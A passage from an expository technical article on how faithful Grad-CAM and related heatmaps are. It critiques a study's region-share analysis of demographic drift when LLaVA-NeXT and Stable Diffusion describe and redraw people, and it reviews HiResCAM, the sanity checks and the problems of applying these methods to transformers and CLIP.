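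*CASE* (2025) introduces a related test that measures how much the most highlighted features overlap between the heatmaps for two labels on the same image. It also proposes a heatmap that removes the part of the gradient shared with labels the network often confuses. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM to the question "Why P, rather than Q?", where P is the predicted label and Q an alternative. Both heatmap methods build the comparison into a single heatmap, as does taking the gradient of the difference between two class scores.

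The evidence for the second label must be something that should appear in a different part of the image from the evidence for the first. "Happy" and "angry" both depend on the face, so equal face shares for those two labels would not be a concern. For "happy" and "sports", a difference in face share near zero would suggest a problem with either the classifier or the heatmaps.

With a vision-language model, the two label words should follow the same text. Li and colleagues found that part of the heatmap for a word comes from earlier words, and *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) calls this "preceding-token context interference". If the earlier words are identical, much of this interference should cancel in the subtraction.

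Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. If the face shares for each label have standard deviation s, and the shares for the two labels have correlation ρ across photographs, the paired difference has standard deviation s√(2(1 − ρ)). With s = 0.17 and ρ = 0.9, this is 0.076, so the average over 100 photographs has a standard error of 0.0076. Comparing 100 photographs of happy people with 100 different photographs of sports would give a standard error of 0.024, about three times as large.

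### When models describe and redraw people

Dogan and colleagues used the region test in January 2026 as part of a larger study at the University of Cambridge. They wanted to know whether the people in pictures change when an image describer and an image generator work from each other's output. LLaVA-NeXT described a photograph, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew a new picture from the description. The new picture could then go back to LLaVA-NeXT for another round. In trial runs, successive descriptions and pictures were very similar, so the main experiments used one round per photograph.

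LLaVA-NeXT also chose the age, gender and ethnicity of the person in each new picture from fixed lists. Dogan and colleagues compared the totals with the labels of the original photographs, and they call the changes demographic drift. In the "dance and music" category of PHASE, the share of women and girls rose from 22.80% in the original photographs to 66.24% in the new pictures, and the share of younger people rose from 33.05% to 85.78%. On RAF-DB, the share of women and girls among happy people rose from 59.14% to 91.96%, while the share of Asian people fell from 16.37% to 0.65%.

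The drift towards younger people appeared for every emotion in both datasets. The drift towards women was statistically significant for every emotion except fear on PHASE. The paper gives 59.14% and 91.96% for happiness on PHASE as well, but the counts in its accuracy table imply a rise from about 50% to 77%. Sports also drifted towards women, from 9% to 20% by the same counts, against the usual stereotype. Caring showed no significant change in gender, but it had only 63 photographs.

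Part of the measured drift may come from a change of labeller. The original photographs came with labels from the datasets, while LLaVA-NeXT labelled the new pictures. If LLaVA-NeXT tends to label people as younger than human annotators do, some drift would appear even if the pictures didn't change. Running LLaVA-NeXT on the original photographs with the same questions would show how much of the drift comes from the labeller.

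### The region shares

Dogan and colleagues looked for an explanation by computing region shares for two activities and two emotions. Their body boxes came from annotations of the original PHASE photographs, so the shares presumably describe those photographs and not the generated pictures. The table gives the mean region share and standard deviation for each label.

| Dataset and label | Hair | Face | Body | Background |
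|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHASE, sports | 0.231 ± 0.135 | 0.227 ± 0.150 | 0.273 ± 0.124 | 0.269 ± 0.170 |
| PHASE, caring | 0.231 ± 0.139 | 0.239 ± 0.145 | 0.280 ± 0.090 | 0.250 ± 0.123 |
| PHASE, happiness | 0.224 ± 0.130 | 0.231 ± 0.174 | 0.270 ± 0.123 | 0.276 ± 0.169 |
| PHASE, anger | 0.234 ± 0.129 | 0.238 ± 0.156 | 0.277 ± 0.113 | 0.251 ± 0.149 |
| RAF-DB, happiness | 0.306 ± 0.152 | 0.320 ± 0.204 | – | 0.374 ± 0.225 |
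| RAF-DB, anger | 0.304 ± 0.153 | 0.342 ± 0.201 | – | 0.354 ± 0.220 |

Dogan and colleagues conclude that the heat often spreads across all regions instead of concentrating on the relevant ones. They consider the high body and background shares reasonable for sports. For caring, they suggest that the slightly higher face and body shares may reflect the expressive nature of comforting or helping someone.

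They are more critical of the results for emotions. For happiness, the background has the highest share in both datasets, ahead of the face. They find the hair shares the most worrying and think the model may be using hair as a shortcut linked to gender, which would plausibly explain the drift. They also show four example heatmaps, two with the heat mostly on the face and two with it mostly on the hair or background, but these don't show how common either pattern is.

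### The same shares next to a flat map

The next table shows each mean minus the flat-map baseline, with an approximate standard error in brackets. The standard error estimates how far a mean might be off by chance, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of photographs. For the face share for happiness on PHASE, it is 0.174/√6,880 = 0.002. The photograph counts come from the study's accuracy table. There may be fewer heatmaps than photographs, because photographs without a valid label got none, but even a quarter as many heatmaps would only double the standard errors.

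| Dataset and label | Photographs | Hair | Face | Body | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHASE, sports | 3,553 | −0.019 (0.002) | −0.023 (0.003) | +0.023 (0.002) | +0.019 (0.003) |
| PHASE, caring | 63 | −0.019 (0.018) | −0.011 (0.018) | +0.030 (0.011) | 0.000 (0.015) |
| PHASE, happiness | 6,880 | −0.026 (0.002) | −0.019 (0.002) | +0.020 (0.001) | +0.026 (0.002) |
| PHASE, anger | 242 | −0.016 (0.008) | −0.012 (0.010) | +0.027 (0.007) | +0.001 (0.010) |
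| RAF-DB, happiness | 4,561 | −0.027 (0.002) | −0.013 (0.003) | – | +0.041 (0.003) |
| RAF-DB, anger | 687 | −0.029 (0.006) | +0.009 (0.008) | – | +0.021 (0.008) |

Every mean is within about 0.04 of the baseline. For happiness and sports, most of the differences are many times their standard errors, so they are probably not due to chance, but large samples can make even trivial differences statistically clear. For caring, only the body share is more than two standard errors from the baseline. The face share for caring is 0.012 higher than for sports. This difference is less than one standard error, so it does not support the idea that the model used carers' expressions.

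Hair scores below the baseline in all six rows, so the activation on hair that worried Dogan and colleagues is less than an even heatmap would produce. The averages give no sign that the model focuses on hair. The model may still use some evidence from hair, since a region can have less heat than average and still contribute to the classification.

Missing hair may also have lowered these averages. The shares in each row add up to 1, apart from rounding, which would happen if every photograph had all the regions or if the researchers counted a missing region as zero. Suppose 8% of the people were bald or wore hats, and the heatmaps were even. Counting the missing hair as zero would give an average hair share of 0.23, close to the figures for PHASE. The other regions would average 0.257, so this could explain the low hair shares but not the low face shares.

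### The face matters no more for emotions than for activities

The predicted gap in face share between emotions and activities is almost absent. On PHASE, the face share is 0.231 for happiness and 0.238 for anger, compared with 0.227 for sports and 0.239 for caring. The difference between happiness and sports is 0.004, with a standard error of about 0.003. The body shares are also similar, at 0.270 for happiness and 0.277 for anger, compared with 0.273 for sports and 0.280 for caring.

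"Happy" fails the limits set earlier for photographs like those in PHASE because its face share is below 0.25. "Sports" and "caring" pass because their body shares are above 0.25. But the body shares for "happy" and "angry" are also above 0.25, so these passes are not evidence that the model recognises sports or caring from the body. "Angry" passes because its combined face and body share is 0.515, above the limit of 0.50, but only because its body share is so high.

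The four PHASE rows are similar. Averaged over the four labels, the shares are 0.230 for hair, 0.234 for the face, 0.275 for the body and 0.262 for the background. Each label's hair and body shares are within 0.006 of these averages, and its face share is within 0.007. The background share varies more, from 0.250 for caring to 0.276 for happiness. Something common to all the photographs, or to the method, probably produced most of the pattern.

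Patchy heat could be the common factor. Hair and faces usually cover less of a whole-scene photograph than bodies and backgrounds do, and random hot spots push the scores of small regions below the flat-map baseline and those of large regions above it. The study doesn't report the regions' areas, so we can't tell from its figures whether patchy heat is responsible. Scoring the heatmaps with borrowed masks would answer that question.

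The study also compares labels across different photographs. The photographs of happy people differ from those of sports in framing, number of people and much else, and the researchers asked about emotions and activities with different prompts. These differences could hide a real effect, as could the choice of layer. The researchers could remove the differences between photographs by forcing LLaVA-NeXT to give the same set of answers for each one: "happiness" and then "anger" to the emotion question, and "sports" to the activity question.

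### What counts as background in RAF-DB

The largest departure from the baseline is the background share for happiness on RAF-DB, 0.374 against 0.333. But RAF-DB has no body region, so its "background" includes the neck, shoulders and clothing, as well as any hair that the segmentation model missed. Heat on a person's neck or collar would raise this score even if the model did not use the setting.

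A separate region for the visible neck and clothing would show how much of the heat is on the actual surroundings. On PHASE, which does have a body region, the background scores only slightly higher than the body for happiness (0.276 versus 0.270).

The face shares on RAF-DB are only 0.320 and 0.342. A blob of heat in the centre of a close-up would normally give the face far more than 0.333, as in the 5 × 5 example, so the RAF-DB heatmaps don't look much like central blobs either. The heat is therefore either spread widely over each photograph or in different places in different photographs.

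### Averages that hide opposite patterns

The shares vary greatly from one photograph to the next. For happiness on PHASE, the face share averages 0.231 with a standard deviation of 0.174. If each heatmap were nearly flat, the standard deviation would be close to zero, so an average near the flat-map baseline does not mean that the heatmaps are flat.

Very different sets of photographs could produce this mean and standard deviation. The face might have a share of 0.40 in half of the photographs and 0.06 in the other half, which gives a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17. A share of 0.17 in nine tenths of them and 0.74 in the rest gives almost the same values. The face stands out in half of the photographs in the first case, but is below the baseline in nearly all of them in the second.

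The average for hair could likewise be below 0.25 even if the model used hair in a minority of photographs and hardly at all in the rest. The averages can neither confirm nor rule out the claim by Dogan and colleagues that *some* predictions rest on hair or background.

Reporting each region's full distribution of shares as a histogram would show whether they form one group or two. A count of the photographs in which each region has the highest share would show how typical the four example heatmaps are. Random hot spots can also produce extreme shares in small regions, so the histogram needs its own baseline, such as the shares from borrowed masks. Plotting the face share against face size would show whether the high values come mainly from close-ups or from faces too small for the heatmap to locate.

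### Results by gender

If the model uses hair as a sign of gender, its heatmaps may differ between women and men. Dogan and colleagues introduce their region results as a comparison across gender groups, but their tables have only one column of shares, headed "Overall", and the appendices contain no region shares by gender.

Such a breakdown can reveal differences that are not visible in an overall average. *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis* (2025) used a method related to Grad-CAM on a vision-language model that was asked whether the main figure in a photograph was a nurse. The model relied more on clothing, posture and background for female nurses, while for male nurses it relied more on the face and skin, which are more likely to reveal gender.

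PHASE has enough photographs to make this comparison for happiness, with 3,465 of women and 3,415 of men. If the standard deviation of the hair share is 0.130 in both groups, the difference between their means would have a standard error of 0.003. For anger, PHASE has only 35 photographs of women and 207 of men, so the standard error would be 0.024, and only a difference of about 0.05 or more would be distinguishable from chance.

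Researchers would still need to interpret a higher hair share for women carefully, because longer hair changes the shape and size of the region. They can remove most of this effect with the paired contrast, by subtracting the hair share for "anger" from the hair share for "happiness" in each photograph and then comparing the average for women with the average for men.

The study does report accuracy by gender. Before the loop, LLaVA-NeXT chose "happiness" for 87.6% of the happy women in PHASE and 76.6% of the happy men. For sports, it was right for 66.7% of the women and 70.7% of the men. These gaps fit common stereotypes, but they could also arise if the women in the collection smiled more openly or the men appeared in more recognisable sports scenes.

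After the loop, the gap for sports grew from 4.0 to 8.4 percentage points. The gap for happiness shrank from 11.0 to 4.9 points on PHASE but grew from 1.9 to 6.5 on RAF-DB, where the overall success rate fell from 84% to 53%. An answer still counted as correct only if it matched the original photograph's label, so a failure after the loop may mean the new picture no longer shows a happy person.

### Whether the shares explain the drift

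Hair could cause the drift only if LLaVA-NeXT used it when writing a description and that description changed what Stable Diffusion drew. The heatmaps cover only the emotion or activity label, which LLaVA-NeXT gave in response to a modified prompt, so they don't show which pixels influenced the rest of the description. Even a very high hair share would therefore leave most of this chain untested.

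Another possible explanation is the wording of the descriptions. Dogan and colleagues found that most used gender-neutral words such as "person" and "they", even when the photograph appeared to show a man or a woman. The descriptions also rarely mentioned age or ethnicity. This left gender, age and ethnicity up to the generator, which may produce young women more often than they appear in the datasets.

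*Learning How To Ask* (2024) describes how a generator fills such gaps. In a loop that began with the words "a happy day", the images gradually changed from a wedding photoshoot to an ordinary garden walk, although each still fitted the original words. In each round, the generator added details that the text had left open, and the captions carried them into the next round. The results were more stable when the loop began with an image.

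Dogan and colleagues also ran a few loops that began with text instead of a photograph, with five rounds for each of seven emotions. Most of the people in the pictures appeared female, young and white. There were too few runs for statistical tests, but no hair in a starting photograph could have caused a wrong description. The generator's own defaults are therefore a likely source of at least part of the drift.

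Two further experiments could separate the causes. Repeatedly giving the generator the same neutral sentence, such as "a happy person", would measure its defaults without a describer. Adding the original person's age, gender and ethnicity to each description would show how much of the drift comes from missing information. If the drift largely disappeared, the describer's use of hair would explain little of it. If it persisted, the added details might have little effect on the generator, or other parts of the description might be making it produce more young women.

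## When the heatmap marks places the model did not use

In the Cambridge study, the face scored no higher for emotions than for activities. LLaVA-NeXT may have used the face equally for both, or the heatmaps may have failed to mark what it used. A heatmap is faithful to the degree that it shows what the model used. Grad-CAM heatmaps can be unfaithful even when researchers compute them correctly and compare the region scores with a good baseline.

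### One weight for the whole feature map

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, which causes errors when later layers use a detector's response differently in different places. Suppose a detector responds to upward curves, and a photo contains one in a smile and another in a garden hammock. The detector's feature map is (2, 0, 0, 2) over the face, hair, body and background. The final layer uses only the face cell, with a weight of 4, so the score for "happy" is 4 × 2 = 8.

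| | Face | Hair | Body | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient of the class score | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM: average gradient (1) × feature map | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cell by cell: gradient × feature map | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM splits the heat equally between the face and the background, although removing the hammock would leave the score at 8. If the hammock produced a response of 6 instead of 2, the heatmap would be (2, 0, 0, 6) and the face's region share would fall to 25%, the same as in a flat heatmap. A second classifier that used only the background cell, also with a weight of 4, would have the same average gradient as the classifier that uses only the face, so their Grad-CAM heatmaps for the original photograph would be identical.

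Averaging can also make Grad-CAM show evidence against a label as evidence for it. If the final layer had a weight of 4 on the face and −2 on the background, the hammock would lower the score from 8 to 4. The average gradient would be 0.5, so Grad-CAM would give both the face and the background a value of 1.

The last row of the table is HiResCAM, the variant that Draelos and Carin proposed. It multiplies each value in a feature map by the gradient in the same cell and then adds up the maps:

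H(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j))

In the example with the negative weight, the values before the ReLU are 8 for the face and −4 for the background, so the heatmap highlights only the face.

### Where the two methods agree

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for a convolutional network with a single linear layer after its last feature maps. In such a network, the class score is a constant plus a weighted sum of all the feature map values:

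y = b + Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) Aₖ(i, j)

The gradient of the class score with respect to Aₖ(i, j) is the weight wₖ(i, j). Multiplying Aₖ(i, j) by this weight and adding over the maps gives the part of the score that comes from cell (i, j). Before the ReLU, the cells of the HiResCAM map therefore add up to the class score minus the constant b.

In networks that average each feature map before the linear layer, all the gradients within a map are equal, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce the same heatmap. These networks include standard versions of ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet. Someone who applies Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet therefore doesn't need to worry that the heatmap marks places the model did not use.

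The proof does not cover networks with several layers after the feature maps, such as VGG, or heatmaps from earlier layers, so HiResCAM is also only an approximation in these cases. The proof does not cover Dogan and colleagues' heatmaps either, because many layers separate the patches in LLaVA-NeXT's image encoder from the score of the label word. Comparing the region shares from Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would show how much the averaging matters, but if they differed, there would be no proof that either was right.

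### The less faithful map can look better

To measure the difference on real photographs, Draelos and Carin altered a ResNet and a DenseNet so that each ended in one linear layer without averaging. They compared heatmaps for the 20 object classes in PASCAL VOC on its 1,449 validation images. HiResCAM's distance from the locations the network used was zero, as the proof requires. Grad-CAM's average distance on the ResNet ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, and was 1.08 for people. These distances confirm that the heatmaps differ, but because they depend on the size of the grid, they don't measure how much less accurate a region score would be.

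They then showed workers on a crowdsourcing site the two heatmaps for the same photograph side by side, without saying which was which. The workers compared 250 pairs on size, smoothness and focus on the labelled object. Each question was answered five times, giving 3,750 judgements. For "person", workers rated Grad-CAM as more focused on the label in 65% of answers and HiResCAM in 22%, and saw no difference in the rest. Workers also chose Grad-CAM more often on focus for 17 of the other 19 labels, all except buses and potted plants.

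Grad-CAM's heatmaps also overlapped more with the objects' outlines than HiResCAM's did. Using the best cutoff for each method, Draelos and Carin measured an average intersection over union of 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet. For people, the figures were 29.4% and 23.5%. They suspect that Grad-CAM's averaging gives too much weight to a few strong feature maps, which happen to cover more of the object than the network used.

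Grad-CAM can therefore overstate a classifier's alignment, the agreement between the regions that score high and those where the evidence should be. If a model recognises sports from a shirt number, its heatmap might still cover the athlete's whole body, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model uses posture. Grad-CAM can also understate alignment. In chest scans, HiResCAM indicated that a network had used the lungs to predict two lung abnormalities, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall.

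Draelos and Carin argue that it is a mistake to choose the heatmap method that overlaps best with the objects, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks or a boat by the water. A faithful heatmap would then miss the train, and the low overlap would be wrongly blamed on the heatmap instead of the network. Overlap can be used to judge a model only if the heatmap is already known to be faithful. Otherwise, a low face share for "happy" might mean that the classifier does not use the face or that the heatmap fails to show that it does, and a high share is just as ambiguous.

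They go further and say that only a proof can establish faithfulness. That would rule out any confident reading of heatmaps from most current models. Experiments can still provide evidence, either by changing the image or by building a network in which the unused pixels are known from the start.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a VGG-based network that can't use the bottom of the image. Its final feature maps have 14 rows, and they permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine to the next layer. The top five rows still take in some pixels from lower down, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows (24%) can't affect the output. The network still chose the right label out of 1,000 for 66.5% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 71.5% without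 this restriction.

The test used two sets of 100 images, each image showing one animal above another of the same kind. In one set, each image joined the top of one photograph to the bottom of another. In the other, an image generator drew the two animals stacked. The lower animal lay mostly in the blind zone, where a faithful heatmap would show no heat.

Their measure is the square root of the sum of squared heatmap values in the blind zone, as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole image. A flat heatmap would score √(54/224) × 100, or about 49.

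| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Flat heatmap | 49 | 49 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The variants Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM calculate the channel weights differently but still use one weight per map, so they have the same problem.

The measure can be converted to a heat share if we assume that the heat is even within the blind zone and even outside it. A score of 22.7 would then mean that the blind zone's mean activation was 41% of that of the rest, and its heat share would be about 12%. If these two parts were the only regions in a region test, the blind zone would have a region share of 29%, even though its pixels can't influence the answer.

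The second animal activates the same detectors as the first, so Grad-CAM cannot mark one without the other. Photographs with several people could cause the same problem. If a classifier uses the smile of the person in the centre but ignores the smile of a spectator at the edge, Grad-CAM may mark both.

A theorem in the same paper suggests that the effect is general. It concerns a small network with random weights, made up of one convolutional layer and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the feature maps. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the photograph isn't black, including in the ignored half. Because the weights are random, the sum over the feature maps is as likely to be negative as positive, but the ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average is positive. The theorem covers only untrained networks, so Taimeskhanov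 and colleagues also ran the experiment on a trained one.

Despite its perfect score, HiResCAM misses some pixels that can affect the classifier's output. It gives no heat to any cell in the bottom nine rows, which leaves 61% of the image blank after enlargement. The blind zone covers only 24% of the image, and some pixels in the other 37% can affect the output through cells higher up. Draelos and Carin's proof applies to cells of the final grid, not the pixels beneath them. In a portrait, a smile in that middle band could influence the answer and still have a HiResCAM value of zero.

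This network was not designed to deceive, but researchers have also fine-tuned a model specifically to make its Grad-CAM heatmaps misleading, in a 2019 study that Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite.

### Randomising the network

A more widely used check tests whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some heatmaps look very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any model. They proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The second trains a network on photographs with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network.

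Grad-CAM passed both tests because its heatmaps changed in each. Guided backpropagation traces gradients back to the pixels and discards the negative ones at each step. It failed the first test because its heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's output by a Grad-CAM heatmap to get sharper detail, also failed. A region test that uses Guided Grad-CAM may therefore be measuring where the image's edges are.

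Grad-CAM passed less clearly on structural similarity, a measure that compares the patterns in two images patch by patch. When Adebayo and colleagues calculated it for a large photograph classifier, Grad-CAM's heatmaps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse and smooth, which may make any two of them look alike.

Passing these tests also does little to show that a heatmap marks the right places. A heatmap can change whenever the weights change and still put half of its heat on a hammock the model did not use. Grad-CAM passed the tests and later marked the blind zone.

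Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question the tests because the results depend on the photographs. Even an untrained network can pick out a single object on a plain background, so a sound method may still produce similar heatmaps for trained and untrained networks.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the trained network had to ignore part of the image. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from a chosen group of five categories determined the label. Guided backpropagation had failed the original test, but in their examples it passed, marking only the espresso for the trained network and both halves for an untrained one. They conclude that the requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. They did not test Grad-CAM, but their criticism applies strongly to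 portraits, which usually show a single centred face.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a different flaw. The tests give higher scores to heatmaps that change more, so a method that produced pure noise would get a nearly perfect score. This is because the structural similarity formula includes the covariance between two heatmaps, which measures how much they rise and fall together. For two heatmaps of random noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is the similarity.

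They also show why randomising a model's upper layers should change a faithful heatmap only partly. The lower layers stay intact, and locations where they respond strongly tend to dominate the later layers. By their theorem, if one group of responses is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger positive total at most about 3% of the time. In one demonstration, they randomised the upper layers of VGG and used a different heatmap method, layer-wise relevance propagation. A person's facial features and hat stood out both before and after, while skin, grass and the surface of a lake kept low values.

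In a region test, eyes and mouths may score high on the heatmap partly because they have more contrast than cheeks or walls. Binder and colleagues recommend randomising the model's weights only to check whether they affect the heatmap at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

A heatmap can persist after a network's layers are randomised partly because the method multiplies by the image. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) compared two versions of a pixel-level method on a network with randomised layers. The version that multiplies by the pixel values stayed about twice as similar to the original heatmap as the version that doesn't. In a text classifier, the difference largely disappeared. Grad-CAM multiplies by feature maps instead of pixels, but these also retain the layout of the photograph. Summing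 the feature maps without weights and scoring the result by region would show how much of a face score is present before the label is used.

### When a cell carries information from elsewhere

HiResCAM's blank band came from cells that take in pixels from outside their own area. In a vision transformer, attention layers mix the patches, so a cell can carry information from anywhere in the image.

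Even an exact method can mark a place the model did not use. For example, suppose a detector responds to a smile with a value of 4 in the face cell and 0 elsewhere. An attention layer then copies half of that value into the background cell, which makes the feature map (4, 0, 0, 2). If the rest of the network averages the cells and multiplies by a positive weight, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree, and both correctly show that a third of the score passes through the background cell, even though the wall in that part of the photograph contributed nothing.

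The amount of mixing depends on where in the network researchers take the feature maps. Wall and colleagues describe six possible points within each transformer layer. A common choice is the point just before a layer's attention step, when all the earlier layers have mixed the patches but that layer has not. Some vision-language models add cross-attention, in which each word draws information from the image patches. After that step, the features correspond to words instead of locations in the photograph, so a heatmap can be made only from the patch features that enter the step or from the attention weights. In an example with one such model, BLIP, the heatmap highlighted different areas depending on the word and the layer.

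Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, avoid the mixing by changing the network so that patches never receive information from one another. Only the class token receives information from the patches, and the class score is the sum of each patch's separate contribution. The heatmap therefore comes directly from the calculation of the score, as in class activation mapping. The design loses some accuracy, which they call a reasonable trade-off. It also requires training a new model, so it can't explain an existing one such as LLaVA-NeXT.

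### Background patches that store information about the whole image

Large transformers also use some patches to store information about the whole image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) examined patches whose lists of numbers have an unusually large norm, or overall size. These outlier patches tend to lie in areas with little detail, such as a plain background. Classifying a photograph from a single outlier patch was much more accurate than classifying it from an ordinary patch, even though the outliers had lost much of the information about their own part of the image. The researchers concluded that the network had learned to recognise redundant patches and reuse them for information about the whole photograph.

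*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) reassesses these claims across several architectures. It reports that the original work defined the outliers as the top 2% of patches by norm and linked them to models with more than 300 million parameters.

A patch with very large values can get very high heat from Grad-CAM, or none if its weighted total is negative. Suppose the background covers 403 of the 576 patches in a 24 × 24 grid, and every region has a mean activation of 0.2. If 12 background patches, about 2% of the grid, rise to 2.0, the background's mean becomes 0.254 and its region share rises from 25% to about 30%. That is a larger departure from the flat-map baseline than any in the Cambridge study. The heat would be on a blank wall, even though the patches there could hold information about the smile.

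The 2023 work addresses this by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and give the network somewhere else to keep this information, but the model has to be retrained. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the outliers to a small set of neurons and redirected their output to an extra token in an already trained model. This method also reduced the artefacts in vision-language models and improved the match between their text and the relevant parts of the image. Researchers could run the region test with and without such a token. If the background score were lower with the token while the model's answers stayed the same, the outliers had probably inflated it.

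### Heatmaps of CLIP that favour the background

CLIP, the model that matches images with text, has a related problem. This matters for the Cambridge study because LLaVA-NeXT's image encoder comes from CLIP. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) compared the features of each image patch with those of a label such as "dog". The similarity was often higher in the background than on the object. This reversal appeared in convolutional and transformer versions of CLIP, and in Grad-CAM heatmaps.

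*Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) attributes the reversal to the pooling step, which combines the patches into one description of the image and shifts features to the opposite regions. Reversing the map showed more accurately where the object was. If that explanation is right, a CLIP model could rely on the person and still get a high background score.

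However, both papers call the heatmaps wrong because the maps contradict what people expect, and Draelos and Carin warn against that inference. CLIP does sometimes rely on backgrounds, as its errors on the videos with mismatched backgrounds showed. If a reversed map fits the object, CLIP's features distinguish the object from its surroundings, but the map doesn't show which of the two raised the score. Dogan and colleagues calculated gradients from LLaVA-NeXT's label word rather than CLIP's similarity score, so the reversal may not apply to their heatmaps.

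### Tests on newer networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 heatmap methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 photographs for each. The table gives Grad-CAM's results for six of the networks. The sensitivity score measures how much the heatmap changes after a tiny change to the photograph, and lower is better.

| Network | Type | Hottest point in the object's box (%) | Heat share in the object's outline (%) | Sensitivity |
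|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 98 | 58 | 0.27 |
| ViT-B/16 | Standard transformer | 93 | 56 | 1.94 |
| Swin-B | Transformer with local attention | 100 | 51 | 0.20 |
| MaxViT-S | Transformer with local and grid attention | 100 | 60 | 0.29 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Transformer with linear attention | 70 | 39 | 1.19 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Transformer with linear attention | 55 | 27 | 1.70 |
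| Random | – | 61 | 18 | – |

Grad-CAM looked perfect on Swin-B in the pointing game, although almost half of the heat lay outside the object. The boxes were so large that a random point landed in one 61% of the time. On the standard transformer, Grad-CAM located objects about as well as on the ResNet but was far less stable, so a region score from a single photograph is less reliable on that transformer.

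On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the object's box less often than a random point would. The network uses linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention and gives every location a view of the whole image. Nishankar and colleagues found that its final features were much more even across the image than Swin-B's. The poor result more likely reflects a failure of Grad-CAM than a network that relied on backgrounds, because the older method of covering the photograph patch by patch put the hottest point in the box 88% of the time on the same network. The two networks also differ in size, so the type of attention may not explain all of the differences between them.

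A heatmap method's success on one network is a poor guide to its success on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by pointing-game score on each network and found an average correlation of 0.35 between the rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. A study that validates Grad-CAM on a ResNet therefore offers little support for using it on a vision-language model.

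*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a worse result for a small transformer. The test deletes the hottest parts of the image first and tracks the model's confidence, so a lower score is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, while deleting parts in random order scored 0.480. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers to trace where information came from, scored 0.221. Grad-CAM took its feature maps from the last layer, where a standard transformer's patches may have almost no gradient, so another layer might have done better. But Grad-CAM also scored between 0.495 and 0.525 on the study's convolutional networks, which suggests the choice of layer was not the only problem.

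Attention rollout isn't an obvious replacement for the region test. On the standard transformer that Nishankar and colleagues tested, the hottest point in its heatmap fell in the object's box 64% of the time, barely more often than a random point would. Attention rollout also doesn't use a class score, so its heatmap is the same for "happy" and "sports", and the difference in face share between the two labels would always be zero.

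## When the region is right but the feature is wrong

Even a faithful heatmap that gives the face a high score may not show which feature of the face the classifier used. A face shows expression, age, gender, skin tone and make-up, often in the same pixels. Suppose a collection has 500 happy people, 400 of them women, and 500 people who aren't happy, 100 of them women. A classifier that identifies gender from the face and answers "happy" for every woman and "not happy" for every man would be right 800 times out of 1,000. If all of its heat were on the face, it would get a perfect face score without using smiles at all.

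Grad-CAM loses information about which feature the classifier used when it adds the weighted feature maps together. Suppose one detector responds to upturned mouths and another to lipstick, and both have a value of 2 in the cell over the mouth. If one classifier gives the first detector a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, and another classifier does the reverse, both heatmaps have a 2 in that cell even though the classifiers use different evidence.

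*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) makes the same argument with bird species. Heatmaps usually highlight the head or upper body regardless of species, so a reader can only guess whether a colour, a texture or the shape of a body part led to the classification. The paper's method makes a separate heatmap for each individual detector and pairs it with reference images, which help a person judge what the detector responds to.

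Dogan and colleagues left age and ethnicity out of their region analysis because these often depend on fine cues, such as facial structure and lighting, that their regions don't isolate. They kept gender because they considered it the easiest attribute to interpret by region. But a classifier can also infer gender from a beard, a jawline or make-up, so a hair score of zero would not rule out a gender shortcut.

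### Doctors and nurses

In the original Grad-CAM paper, heat on the face was a warning sign. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each label from a popular image search engine. The network did well on validation images but generalised less well, with an accuracy of 82%.

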